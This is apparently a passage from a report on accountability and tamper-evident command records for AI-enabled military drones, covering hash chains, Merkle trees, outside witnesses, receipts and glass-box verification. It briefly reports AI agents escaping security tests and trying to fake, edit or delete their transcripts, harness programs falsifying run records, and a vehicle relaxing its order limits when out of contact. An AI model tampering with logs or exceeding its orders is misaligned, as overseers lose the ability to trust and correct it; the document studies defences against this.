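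In one fictional example, a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The commander's order puts concealment ahead of speed and requires the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour around it adds 7%. The vehicle's report does not get through, so it takes the detour without waiting for an answer. The commander approves partway through the detour, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

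That outcome is hard to object to, since a chip that strictly enforced the 5% limit might have left the soldier beside the tree. But Hepworth and colleagues have the vehicle relax its constraints when it loses contact, to serve the commander's wider purpose. An armed drone built on the same principle could leave its permitted square to pursue a launcher. Its commander could then approve the strike afterwards if it succeeded, or disown it if it killed a farmer. To guard against this, an order should specify which limits a machine may relax, and the command record should include the time of each approval so that a reviewer can distinguish prior permission from later endorsement.

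Vague orders also make fault harder to analyse. When Du and Chen changed only the duties that applied in their incidents, and not the facts, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. If Ruiz orders her drones to "neutralise threats in the valley", almost any strike complies. The drones have broken no rule, and Ruiz can say that she never meant the grain truck. An order format reduces this problem if it requires a class of target. Ruiz could still define that class too broadly, but she would then have signed an order that named it.

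### Signing a plan that a machine wrote

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) argues that a commander can set limits long before a machine acts and still bear moral and legal responsibility for what it does. Devitt bases this on the advance care directive, in which a patient chooses treatment for a time when they will be unable to decide. A commander's "advance control directive" would describe the machine and the conditions it can handle, the permitted missions, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, who is responsible for what, and the records the machine must keep. The commander would prepare it with lawyers and technical experts, using simulations that slow fast events to a speed people can follow.

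Devitt requires more than a signature. The commander must also be free to decide, know the circumstances and be capable of acting on that knowledge. Partial information, excessive trust in a machine and box-ticking undermine these conditions. She concedes that medical directives have a poor record, because illness rarely unfolds as the patient imagined. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to functions that people are able to plan for, and that the machine cannot then depart from what was planned. This is a fair answer for a drone with fixed rules on a chip, but not for the vehicle that took the 7% detour.

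Others doubt that approving a machine's plan involves much judgement. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, which introduces a collection of articles, asks whether human operators can remain more than "morally inert actioning devices". Its editors, who include Assaad, point out that AI can affect which options a commander sees, how they appear and how quickly the commander must choose. In the story of the wounded soldier, for example, the commander weighs three routes carefully and adjusts the terms of the mission, but can choose only from the routes the vehicle proposed.

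The more plans an officer must approve, the more doubt there is that she considered each one. An officer who must approve 50 an hour has 72 seconds for each. A command record could show which system drafted the plan, what the screen displayed, how long the plan stayed open, and what the officer changed or rejected. If Ruiz signed a 30-page plan nine seconds after it appeared, a court would have good reason to doubt that she had considered the farm beside the target. She would still be the issuer, and her haste might count as evidence that she failed to take feasible precautions. A long viewing time is weaker evidence that she did consider the farm, since she may have left the plan open without reading it.

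On this evidence, a commander can be responsible for what a machine does under an advance directive if the commander understood and shaped the directive and the machine stays within it. A signature alone does not show that either condition was met.

### When the model changes after the order

The effect of an order written in ordinary language also depends on the model that interprets it. Suppose a standing order requires the planning AI to report "suspicious vehicles". On Monday the model reports only vehicles that stop beside the road. That night technicians install an update, and on Tuesday the model also reports every vehicle with a covered load. The update has changed the order's effect without changing its text, hash or signature.

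AULA registers the state of each model as well as its identity, and checks both again at intervals. An unauthorised learning update can cause the machine to lose its authority. The register also links the version in use to the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons, because an updated system may differ from the one the lawyers reviewed. A hash of the model file would show that the file had changed, but to learn whether the change mattered, the force would have to run old orders through both versions and compare the results.

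To rerun the event, an investigator also needs the old model and the software that ran it. Du and Chen found that even processing several requests at once could make a rerun differ from the original. For a trial decades later, an archivist would therefore have to preserve a working computer system as well as the signed orders.

Ruiz did not choose the update, so someone else should answer for it. Under Australia's rule, that person is the accountable officer for the AI-enabled function. According to the Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), this officer changes as a system moves between stages, for example from acquisition into service. Before handing over, the outgoing officer must set out the system's risks, limitations and controls. Officers must document these transfers and any delegations through the chain of command,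 and they remain accountable for tasks they delegate.

This rule should let investigators identify an officer to hold accountable for the faulty boundary checks on drones 3 and 8, but that officer may not be the person who ordered the strike. The policy's examples of accountable officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who do not have to command the drones in battle. AULA would record both the accountable officer and the officer who approved the mission plan, and reviewers should not confuse the two.

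The Department of Defence tells officers to document delegations "appropriately" but does not specify a format, and its policy does not mention digital signatures or protection against later changes. An officer could comply by putting a note in an ordinary file, and someone could rewrite that note after a strike.

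## How a log is built so that changes show

After drones 3 and 8 hit the grain truck, the simplest way to excuse the strike would be to move the boundary in order 418 out by 500 metres, so that the truck appeared to have been a permitted target. Ruiz's signature stops other people from making that change, but she could sign a second version under the same number and have a friend in the records office swap the files. They would also have to replace the planning AI's task message, because it contains the hash of the original order. Engineers can build the log so that anyone who changes an entry must also replace every later one. This enforces an append-only log, in which people may add entries but not change or remove them.

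### Linking each entry to the one before

The recorder first puts each entry into a fixed format, because "09:00" and "9:00" have different hashes. It then hashes the entry together with the hash of the previous one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, ‖ means "joined to", and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash, and the resulting sequence is called a hash chain.

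A toy hash function shows the effect. A number stands for the text of each order. Starting from 0, the function multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the order's number, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. Moving the boundary in order 418 changes its number from 35 to 36.

| Entry | Number for the text | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 417 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Order 418 | 35, edited to 36 | 41 | 42 |
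| Order 419 | 50 | 72 | 82 |

If Ruiz's friend edits only the text, a checker computes 42 for order 418 but finds 41 in the file. If the friend corrects that hash, the mismatch moves to order 419, where the file has 72 and the checker computes 82. The friend has to replace every hash to the end of the log, and the last hash will then differ from any copy someone made earlier. With the toy function, the friend could instead find another text with the hash 41, such as one numbered 132, but nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256.

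The last entry is the weak point, because no later hash depends on it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a recorder for civilian AI agents and tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them and missed those at the final event. (The 90% rate reflects their choice of positions, so it does not predict how often a chain would catch a real intruder.)

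### A tree with short proofs

Checking a chain takes a lot of data. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, considered a log of 80 million events. To prove that a randomly chosen event is in a chain of that length, the keeper of the log must send 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. Their alternative builds on the Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. With eight orders it looks like this:

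```
                 H1-8
              /        \
         H1-4            H5-8
        /    \          /    \
     H1-2    H3-4    H5-6    H7-8
     /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
    H1  H2  H3  H4  H5  H6  H7  H8
```

H1 is the hash of the first order, H2 is the hash of the second, and H1-2 is the hash of H1 and H2 joined together. Hashes are combined in this way up to H1-8, which depends on every order. The keeper signs H1-8 together with the number of entries, and the signed result is the log head.

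An inspector who has the log head and a copy of order 3 can check whether the order is in the log without seeing any other order. The keeper sends the hashes H4, H1-2 and H5-8. The inspector hashes order 3 to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H3-4, combines that with H1-2 to get H1-4, and combines that with H5-8. If the result equals H1-8, order 3 is in the log exactly as the inspector has it.

A second kind of proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's. Suppose the log had six orders yesterday, and its head was the hash of H1-4 and H5-6. The keeper now sends H1-4, H5-6 and H7-8. The inspector hashes the first two together and checks the result against yesterday's head, then uses all three to compute today's. If the keeper had altered order 2 overnight, H1-4 would have changed, and no set of hashes could match both heads.

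In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling put a 0 in front of each entry before hashing it and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes. Without these prefixes, a dishonest keeper could present a joined pair of hashes as a logged entry.

Doubling the log adds only one hash to the first kind of proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For the 72,000 messages from Drone Company B's three-hour watch, it would need 17 hashes, or 544 bytes.

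Crosby and Wallach reported an average proof of 3,100 bytes for their 80 million events, which looks large beside these figures. A tree of that size has 27 levels, so one modern 32-byte hash per level would take 864 bytes. Their hashes were only 20 bytes, but each came with 20 bytes of data for searching the log, and a proof could include hashes along two paths through the tree. That makes up to 54 items of 40 bytes, or 2,160 bytes. The event itself and the file format probably account for most of the rest. The reported size is therefore sound for their design, but a simpler log can have smaller proofs.

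### Heads held outside the command

A hash tree can't stop someone who controls the whole log from rewriting it. Ruiz's friend could change order 418, recompute every hash above it and sign a new head, and the new tree would pass every internal check. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a recorder for AI agents on personal computers. When Zhang edited one event directly in the database, its proof no longer matched the original head. But Zhang acknowledges that PunkGo has no defence against someone with full control of the computer rebuilding the tree. Kodathala likewise accepts that someone with enough access could rewrite his system's entire log, and that only a head stored elsewhere would reveal the change.

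The intruder could also be one of the machines. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research into AI agents that got out of OpenAI's security tests this year. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and the investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete the transcripts. A planning AI should therefore have no access to the recorder except to submit entries.

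The remedy is to send each log head to outside holders, which keep copies and are independent of the military command. A parliament's audit office, a court or an inspectorate could serve. Once these holders have the head that covers the original order 418, the records office can still change the order, but it cannot produce a valid proof that connects the changed log to the old head. Crosby and Wallach stress that somebody must ask for these proofs. If the records office knows that nobody will check a particular head, it can rewrite the entries that only that head protects without being detected.

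Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* adds outside holders, called witnesses, to a public directory of encryption keys. A witness stores only the latest head. When the keeper presents a new head, the witness checks the proof that it extends the old one, then countersigns it. A small office could do this work. Witnesses don't need to read the entries, so someone else has to look for unlawful orders.

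### Different logs for different holders

A dishonest keeper can also maintain two logs. The audit office receives heads from a log with the original order 418, and the court from one with the wider boundary. Each log grows consistently, so each holder's checks succeed. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, neither a chain nor a tree revealed any such fork until the researchers compared it with an externally stored head.

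The audit office and the court can expose the fork by comparing heads. If both have a head for 5,000 entries and the hashes differ, the keeper has signed two incompatible histories and cannot plausibly blame a transmission error. If one head covers 5,000 entries and the other 6,000, they ask the keeper to prove that the longer log extends the shorter one. They can still detect the fork long after it occurs, because every later head in each log depends on that log's version of order 418.

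Countersignatures can make the comparison automatic, but the number required matters. Suppose there are three holders, and drones accept any head that two of them have countersigned. One dishonest holder can defeat this rule by countersigning both versions, while the keeper shows the first version to one honest holder and the second to the other. With four holders and a threshold of three, the keeper would need two dishonest holders. If only three countersignatures out of ten are required, two separate groups could approve different logs even if every holder is honest. Valsorda therefore proposes that the keeper regularly show countersignatures from at least eight of the ten to those who inspect the log.

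### The logs behind website certificates

Certificate Transparency applies these ideas to the public internet. Its logs record website certificates, which are signed files that link a site's name to its public key. The company issuing a certificate submits it to a log and receives a signed promise to include it within a set time. Chrome, Safari and some other browsers reject certificates without such promises. Anyone can read the logs, so site owners can look for certificates they did not request. If browsers had enforced this in 2011, the intruders at DigiNotar would have had to submit their false Google certificate to a public log, where Google could have seen it.

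Kong, James and colleagues (2026) report in *CTng* that six loggers now operate and 13 organisations run monitors that search the logs for suspicious certificates. The precedent is weaker on forks, in which a log shows different versions to different users. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log could do this. Engineers have proposed ways for users to compare heads, but nobody has standardised or deployed them. Browsers typically rely instead on promises from two logs to include the certificate. The certificate issuer chooses the two logs from an approved list, and a log can sign a promise and then fail to include the certificate.

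Kong and colleagues propose that the monitors agree on a single version of each log before browsers rely on it. Their prototype handled more than the current worldwide load with 32 monitors, and it tolerates up to eight corrupt ones.

The checksum database for the Go programming language is a closer model for a defence ministry, because one organisation, Google, both writes the entries and keeps the log. It stores a hash of each version of each published software module. Go's download tool requires proof that the hash is in the log, whereas Certificate Transparency accepts a promise that the entry will be added. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that users don't have to trust the log because independent parties check it continuously. Both systems benefit from being public, since thousands of strangers have a reason to check them,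 but a command record would have far fewer readers.

### Machines out of contact

These systems assume a working internet connection, which an armed force often lacks. Suppose drone 3 had lost contact at 10:15, struck the truck at 10:40 and regained contact at 14:05. It could keep its own hash chain while offline and upload it once reconnected. But as Brömme points out for outside logs in general, the upload would prove only that the strike report existed by 14:05. Anyone who controlled the drone could have rewritten the report between 10:40 and 14:05.

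Nearby machines can shorten that gap. If drones 3 and 8 exchange heads by short-range radio every five minutes and each records the other's head in its own chain, then after 10:45 an editor would have to alter both chains. Maniatis and Baker (2002), in *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement*, proposed links of this kind between services that distrust one another. An ally's aircraft would offer more protection than a second drone with the same owner, who might control both.

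Under radio silence, even a short transmission could reveal a drone's position, but the drone can still listen. Headquarters could broadcast the current log head for the drone to copy into its next entry, which would show that the drone wrote that entry after the broadcast. This would expose a strike report prepared before the mission, but not one rewritten on the way home. For a long silent patrol, the force has to rely on a sealed recorder that the drone's other software cannot alter.

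An isolated machine also cannot compare its version of the log with anyone else's. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, illustrates this problem with the iPhone from the FBI's San Bernardino case. Comparing heads would not protect a phone cut off from everyone except the people trying to unlock it, but countersignatures would, because they can arrive with the software update. Headquarters could similarly send order 418 with its proof and a countersigned head. The drone would check them offline against public keys that technicians had installed before launch.

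Clock errors do less damage if the log doesn't rely on clocks for the order of events. If drone 3's clock is six minutes slow, it will record the 10:40 strike at 10:34, but the sequence numbers and hash links will still show that the command to fire came after the task from the planning AI. Ordering events across several drones requires each message to cite the ones it depends on, because the order of uploads shows only which drone regained contact first. The log should therefore store both the drone's own time and the time of receipt.

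Late uploads also scatter the entries about one incident across the log. Crosby and Wallach label each branch of the tree with the earliest and latest times of the entries beneath it, so an investigator can ask for everything dated between 10:30 and 10:50 and receive proof that the keeper has left out no matching entry in the log.

If an enemy captures drone 3, its signing key may be usable until the credential office revokes it. The captors could add false entries and rewrite any that the drone had not yet uploaded, but the heads kept by outside holders would reveal any change to the earlier ones. The recorder can also derive a new key after each entry and erase the old one, so that the captors find only the current key, which they cannot use to forge older entries. This protects an entry only if the recorder finishes it before the attacker takes control. A short gap always separates an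 event from its entry, and an attacker can lengthen it by flooding the recorder with other events.

### Delay and bandwidth

Hashing adds little delay. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder took a median of 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the program stopped to build a tree and sign a transaction. It could do part of that work in the background. PunkGo took 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action and handled about 400 actions a second. Kodathala's gateway, which also decides whether to allow each action, added at most 0.03 milliseconds.

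Drone Company B produces fewer than seven messages a second, so even PunkGo has ample capacity. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested on an Apple computer with mostly synthetic events, and Zhang tested on a powerful desktop. A drone's processor may be much slower, but even at a hundredth of the Apple computer's speed, it would record a typical event in about five milliseconds.

However, PunkGo is slow with long logs. At 10,000 entries it needed 19 milliseconds to produce a proof, because it loaded every hash in the log to select 14 of them. Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries as impractical. This is a fault in the program, since Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype produced 8,600 proofs a second for recent entries in its much larger log.

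Waiting for outside holders takes longer than hashing. Valsorda's countersignatures add as much as a second over the internet. That delay is acceptable for an order to watch a road, but perhaps not for an order to shoot down an incoming missile. A force could let defensive fire go ahead and log it immediately afterwards, but this would leave a short period in which someone could alter the record.

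Signatures use more bandwidth than hashes. Entries of 512 bytes, the size Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, would total about 37 megabytes for the company's three-hour watch. Signing each of the 72,000 messages with the smallest ML-DSA signature, at 2,420 bytes, would add another 174 megabytes. If the drones instead combined their routine reports into one tree a minute and signed only its head, the signatures would take less than half a megabyte.

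Web engineers face the same problem. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the log into website certificates, partly because post-quantum signatures are large. Google plans to start introducing the design in 2027, according to Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Reimagined with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026).

A single order can still be slow to send. Suppose order 418 is sent with a 640-byte proof and four signatures, from Ruiz, the keeper and two outside holders. With ML-DSA signatures, these total 10,320 bytes and take 34 seconds to send over a 2,400-bit-per-second radio link. The 64-byte signatures common today would reduce that to three seconds but would not withstand an attack by a quantum computer. On such a slow link, headquarters might log the order first and send the drone only Ruiz's signature with it. The outside holders would still have evidence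 of the order, but the drone could not check that headquarters had logged it.

### What a public blockchain adds

A public blockchain is a log that many computers maintain jointly, under rules that make it very hard for any one of them to rewrite. Bindschaedler and colleagues group events into batches and put a 32-byte hash of each batch on such a chain, along with a link to the previous batch. The events are stored elsewhere. With 100 events in a batch, they estimate that logging 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The estimates combine measured computing work with assumed fees.

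The blockchain serves as the outside holder, so nobody has to choose one. The hashes on it remain if the keeper shuts down, and two parties who look up the same batch see the same hash. But readers need to know in advance which account on the chain belongs to the force, since anyone can publish hashes.

The chain does not preserve the orders. If the force destroys order 418 and every copy, the hash shows that a record existed, but nobody can recover its text. The chain also doesn't show whether an entry is true or reveal an order that nobody logged. The keeper can delay publication and rewrite entries in the meantime, so someone has to watch for late batches. Jamming can also prevent a drone from reaching the blockchain.

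Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test their system against a log with countersigned heads, and they accept that such a log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on auditors. A country can name several outside holders of the heads in law, and a blockchain then adds little beyond another copy. A blockchain would be more useful to two hostile states investigating a clash between their drones, because they might not agree on any institution to hold the heads.

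## Orders that never reach the log

Suppose drone 5 hit a farmhouse at 11:20, forty minutes after the strike on the grain truck, and the log contains neither an order for this second strike nor a report of it. Every signature in the log is valid, the hashes match, and the outside holders agree on the log head. The log has integrity, because nobody has changed its entries, but it is incomplete.

### Why an intact log can hide a strike

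Better cryptography cannot close this gap. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing two possible histories that leave the same log. In Ruiz's case, the claim to check is that no drone fired without an order. In the first history, only drones 3 and 8 fired, both under order 418. In the second, drone 5 also fired, without an order, and nobody logged it. A reviewer who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both histories. The claim is true only in the first, so the reviewer can only answer that the log does not settle it. The outside holders cannot help, because their log heads are also the same in both histories.

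Suppose a force claims that drone 5 fired only when ordered, and its log shows no order for a launch at 11:20. If an ally's radar recorded drone 5 launching a missile at that time, the claim is false, provided the reviewer knows that the log of orders is complete. If the log may have gaps, either drone 5 fired without an order or somebody failed to log one. Proving the claim true is much harder, because it takes a record that would have caught any unlogged launch, from a source the force does not control.

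Zhao cites an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues (*Hearsay*, 2026) on programs that run AI agents and also write the record of each run. The researchers made one program falsify its record in 28 runs, omitting a reply from the AI model in 14 and adding an invented sentence in the other 14. The program's own hash chain flagged none of the 28, because it sealed whatever the program wrote. A second log, kept outside the program, exposed all 28.

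That test was easy because the researchers knew what was false. In a harder one, they fixed the rules for comparing the two logs before any of the records existed. Comparing the logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Careful reading caught a smaller share in a separate set of altered records, where the best AI reader noticed about half and three-person panels, deciding by majority, noticed 37%. Omissions don't always indicate tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used program for coding agents, left some of the model's requests out of its records in 19 of 28 runs without any interference.

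An outside log's usefulness depends on where it records. Dai and colleagues logged both the messages between program and model and the processes that ran on the computer. When they made a program tell the model the same falsehood that it wrote in its record, the message log contained the falsehood too. The process log exposed it in all 11 runs where there was a failure for the program to conceal. On a drone, a sensor that detects a missile leaving the rail is therefore more useful than a second copy of the drone's messages. The sensor's log should also have a different keeper from the message log, because a ministry that kept both could leave the farmhouse out of each.

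### What a complete record cannot certify

Even a complete record has limits as evidence of fault. Du and Chen, whose Audita system traces an outcome back through signed messages, prove this for any auditor who relies only on the record. If machines that follow their rules sometimes make mistakes, no test can both clear every machine that followed its rules and catch every machine whose wrong output caused harm.

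Suppose a drone may strike only vehicles that its software rates at least 90% likely to be rocket launchers. It rates a grain truck at 93% and fires. The test has to clear the drone of breaking the rule but still catch that it misidentified the truck. To catch that mistake, the auditor must know what the vehicle really was, which is what the drone was supposed to work out. The record can therefore show that a machine kept its rules, but not that it chose the right targets.

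Du and Chen report that if someone removes an entry after the log has sealed it, Audita flags the gap, names the missing entry's author and widens the range of its responsibility estimate. In 450 tests, the wider range always contained the correct value, so destroying evidence never cleared a guilty party. This doesn't help with the farmhouse strike, because the log never contained an entry for it.

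### Refusing any order without a receipt

The most direct remedy is to make machines obey only logged orders. Headquarters sends each order with a receipt containing the countersigned log head and a proof that the log head covers the order, and the drone refuses any order without one. As with website certificates, a promise to log the order later is not enough. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference design for AI systems, has a similar rule. Its checkpoint writes each permitted act to the log before passing it on, and refuses the act if the write fails.

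Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a program that decides what AI agents may do. The program wrote each decision to a hash-chained log before answering, and gave no decision if it could not write. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or cut off parts of the system in 13 ways over 70 runs. Among 155,946 requests, no agent received a decision that was missing from the log.

Shaw then let the database confirm entries before writing them to disk. Crashes erased seven decisions that agents had already received, yet every chain still passed its checks, because the entries that remain after a chain loses its newest ones still link correctly. The keeper of a command record should therefore issue a receipt only once the entry is safely stored.

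One chain on a laptop typically handled 58 decisions a second while answering 99% of requests within half a second, which is ample for Drone Company B. However, 3.6% of the decisions in the fault tests arrived too late for an agent to use. The log still included them, so a logged permission to fire does not show that anyone fired. The drone has to log the launch separately.

The larger weakness is any route to the weapon that avoids the check. Shaw leaves such routes out of the study, and the AAM/5C design assumes there are none. A designer has to list every input that can steer or fire the drone, including test equipment and the maintenance port, and confirm that each one passes through the check. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest how an outside inspector could verify part of this. A secure chip would sign a statement identifying the software the checkpoint is running, and the inspector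 would compare that software with the published version. They have not built this, and it would work only if the chip's key stayed secret and no other route to the weapon existed.

### When the log is out of reach

A drone under jamming may be unable to obtain a receipt. If it refuses every unlogged order, an enemy can disarm it by blocking the log, but accepting such orders makes logging optional whenever the link fails. Shaw's system can be set to do either. Under the permissive setting, the agent's software saves a gap marker to its own disk before it acts, recording that the action went ahead without a decision, and delivers the marker later. This setting was the default, so a designer should check how a system is configured before assuming that it refuses unlogged orders.

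A force could reserve the permissive setting for defensive fire that cannot wait, and still require a receipt before any drone strikes a building. Each marker should record what triggered the bypass and who, if anyone, invoked it. The outside holders should receive the markers as soon as the link returns, because a marker stored only on the weapon is lost if the weapon is destroyed. A reviewer has reason to investigate if a unit's bypasses rise from two a month to forty.

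Each marker also needs the same ID as the decision it replaces. In one of Shaw's tests, 65 actions appeared in the records twice, once as approved and once as bypassed, because the agent had stopped waiting just before the decision arrived.

### Missing numbers and missing reports

Serial numbers make some omissions easy to detect. If Ruiz's orders go from 421 to 423, a reviewer can ask for 422. Ruiz may have abandoned it as a draft, so the log should require an entry for each cancelled number. Numbering cannot reveal an order that never received a number, or one missing from the end of the series unless somebody else knows the last number she used. Batches of entries have the same limit. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder reveals a missing batch but not an event that never entered its batch, and they state that completeness is not among their goals.

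A reviewer also has to know which records an order should have produced. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) proposes fixing the list of expected records before anyone examines the log. Order 417, to watch a road without firing, should produce vehicle reports and no launch records. Order 418 should produce a task for each drone and, by a set time such as 13:00, a report of what each one did.

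If drone 3 is out of contact at noon, nothing is missing yet, because its report is not due until 13:00. At 13:00, the record is incomplete if the reviewer has searched every place where a delivered report could be and found none. If the reviewer has seen only part of headquarters' files, the right finding is "unknown". A report that arrives at 14:05 completes the record, but someone should still explain the missed deadline.

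The keeper might also have the entry and not hand it over. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a log that returns ten entries when twenty match the request. All ten pass their checks, because each check shows only that an entry is in the log. The paper suggests three remedies:

- The keeper signs a statement that the answer is exhaustive, which at least turns a later discovery into proof of a false statement.
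- The reviewer downloads the whole log and searches it without the keeper's help.
- The force submits every entry to several independent logs, so that one keeper cannot suppress it alone.

### The glass box

A recorder on the weapon can reveal a launch even if nobody logged an order. Gubrud and Altmann designed one in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of researchers. They wanted a treaty that would ban weapons that choose their own targets but allow remotely controlled ones. The two kinds may differ only in their software, which a state could change after an inspection, so Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking after each attack whether a person had commanded it.

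The console records the video and data on the operator's screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands it receives, and codes for the accountable operator and commander. The state keeps this recording. A sealed device on the console stores the time of the attack command and a hash of the recording up to and including the commands to select and attack the target. The hash and time form the "use of force identifier". Gubrud and Altmann call the device a glass box because, unlike a black box, its hardware and software would be open to everyone.

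A second glass box sits on the weapon. It detects the launch through its own sensor, a signal from the weapon, or both, and stores the time with a hash of the weapon's data. Immediately after the attack, the console sends the identifier to this box. Inspectors from a treaty body visit periodically, check that the boxes work and download their contents. If an attack looks suspicious, the body asks the state for the original recording and computes its hash. A match shows that nobody has altered the recording since the attack.

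For a worked example, suppose that drones 5 and 12 were under remote control and that drone 12 fired a missile at 11:05.

| | Drone 12 | Drone 5 (farmhouse) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack command at the console | 11:05:07 | None |
| Launch that the weapon's box detected | 11:05:09 | 11:20:31 |
| Identifier in the weapon's box | Hash 9c41…, time 11:05:07 | None |
| State's recording | Produces the hash 9c41… | None |

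The command to drone 12 came two seconds before the launch, so it could have caused the launch. The identifier in the weapon's box shows that this drone was in contact with this console. Drone 5's box records a launch but no identifier. The drone may have fired on its own, or someone may have commanded it from an unregistered console. If the radio link had lost the identifier, the console's box would still contain one for about 11:20. It does not, so the state has to explain the launch.

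Checking that the command came before the launch is necessary but weak, because the 11:05 command also came before the 11:20 launch. A designer also has to tie each identifier to one weapon and one launch, and set a maximum delay between command and launch. The clocks must agree closely too. If drone 12's clock were three seconds slow, its launch would appear to come one second before the command.

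The glass box cannot stop an unlogged attack, because the identifier reaches the weapon only after the shot. It was also designed for weapons with an operator at a console. A drone that selects a launcher for itself under order 418 has no operator, and the proposed treaty would have banned such a drone. For automated forces, the weapon's box could instead store the hash of the logged order and its receipt with each launch. An inspector would then check that the launch fell within the order's period.

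Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a command was "the action of a particular person". They claim only that a force can produce evidence that someone gave the command and make that evidence hard to forge. The identity codes might be stored in physical keys that the operator and commander must guard, but people can lend those keys, as they lend smart cards. The video may show whose hands were on the controls, but it does not show who told the operator to fire.

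*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) adapts the scheme to weapons that destroy themselves in the attack. The weapons would send their data to the control station beforehand, and the station would compute both hashes. This preserves the data, but the launching side then keeps all the evidence, which removes the main advantage of a separate recorder. Altmann would also let the treaty body download identifiers remotely and request recordings some months later. It would choose attacks at random or in response to doubts, for example if a swarm split into more groups than its operators could plausibly control.

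Altmann says that the scheme still needs testing and that nobody has systematically studied how states might cheat. The treaty body does not exist. According to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, states were due to vote at the UN in 2026 on whether to start negotiating a treaty. Altmann suggests that without a treaty, a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes, much as an outside holder keeps log heads.

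### Counting missiles and flight hours

Inspectors can also check the log against missile stocks, because a launch uses up a missile whether or not anyone logs it. Suppose Drone Company B starts the week with 60 missiles and receives 20 more. The log lists nine launches, so 71 missiles should remain. If inspectors count 69, two are unaccounted for. Someone may have miscounted or stolen them, or drones may have fired them without a logged order.

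Flight hours can narrow the search. If drone 5's motor has run for 12.5 hours and its logged flights total 10, the inspectors know which drone to examine. Fuel is a much weaker check. If the company burns 2,000 litres a week, and wind and load make that figure uncertain by 5%, or 100 litres, an unlogged flight of 2.5 hours at five litres an hour uses only 12.5 litres, which is too little to detect.

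Totals can also match by accident, because an unlogged launch and a logged launch that never happened cancel out. Zhao therefore recommends reconciling records in both directions. Here, that means using serial numbers to trace every used missile to a log entry and every logged launch to a missile. The counts also need a source outside the unit, such as the manufacturer's delivery records, since a commander who controls the log may also control the storeroom.

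After the strike, investigators may find evidence that the force cannot take back. Kallenborn (2025) notes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that recovered drones can yield flight logs, images and video, and that specialists can trace the drones' components. Fragments at the farmhouse might bear the serial number of one of the two missing missiles. But Kallenborn warns that military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data.

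These counts detect only actions that use something up, so they would miss an unlogged instruction to film a protest instead of a road. They would also miss an unlogged instruction that sent drone 5's missile into the farmhouse if the drone had a logged order to hit a launcher, because that order would account for the missile.

### Orders behind the order

A receipt rule covers only what the machine receives. Suppose a general telephones Ruiz and tells her to destroy the farmhouse, and she signs and logs an order to do so. The drone obeys a valid order, the missile count is correct, and the log names Ruiz as the issuer. But the general's call, which was also an order, is missing from the command record. Captain Medina's spoken briefing before My Lai was missing from the record in the same way, and leaders have used unrecorded channels in many other cases.

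Du and Chen measured this loss in simulations by moving 31% of the coordination off the recorded channel. This hid 0.157 of the responsibility, on their scale, from the auditor. In 1,200 trials, however, the auditor never assigned anyone too much responsibility. The record would therefore still describe Ruiz's part in the strike correctly but omit the general's.

A required field in the order could reduce this loss. Ruiz would have to state who instructed her or that nobody did, and the logging system would notify anyone she named, who could confirm or dispute her claim. She has a reason to answer truthfully, because if she names nobody, she appears to have acted alone. She may still leave the general out if she fears him more than a court.

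The log should also include standing instructions, such as one to treat every covered truck near the border as hostile. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes recording rules of engagement, targeting directives and the commander's intent as formal documents that a legal officer reviews. A force that adopts a command record should enter its existing instructions on the first day, because machines will otherwise act on earlier orders that were never recorded.

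Like the update to the planning AI, changes to software settings can act as orders. Suppose a drone's software rates four of the vehicles that pass it in a day at least 90% likely to be launchers, and 30 at least 70% likely. If technicians lower the threshold for a strike from 90% to 70%, the number of permitted targets rises from four to 30 without a new order. The drone should therefore reject any such change that lacks an issuer and a receipt.

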